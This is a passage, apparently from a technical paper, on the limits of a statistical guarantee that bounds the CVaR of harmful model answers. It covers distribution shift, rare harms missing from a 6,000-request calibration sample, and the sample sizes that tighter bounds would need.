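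The guarantee covers only requests from the same distribution as the sample, so it could fail if users start sending more adversarial requests. Like CVaR itself, it can also allow rare extreme harms. The strictest limit in the experiments was a CVaR of 0.15 over the worst 10% of requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could meet this limit while giving answers with the worst possible rating to 1.5% of requests.

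A harm that affects one request in 10,000 has a 55% chance of being absent from a set of 6,000 calibration requests. If it is absent, neither the estimated risk nor the main version's margin will include it. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving it out changes CVaR at 10% by at most 0.001, but only because even a catastrophe can't score above 1. If the scale went up to 10,000, leaving it out could change CVaR by 10.

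The simpler of the two versions that hold for any sample size does allow for unseen harms. With 6,000 requests and 95% confidence, it assigns the worst possible loss to the top 1.75% of requests, so it can't certify that CVaR at 1% is below that loss. Reducing the share to 0.1% would take about 1.8 million requests with human-rated answers.
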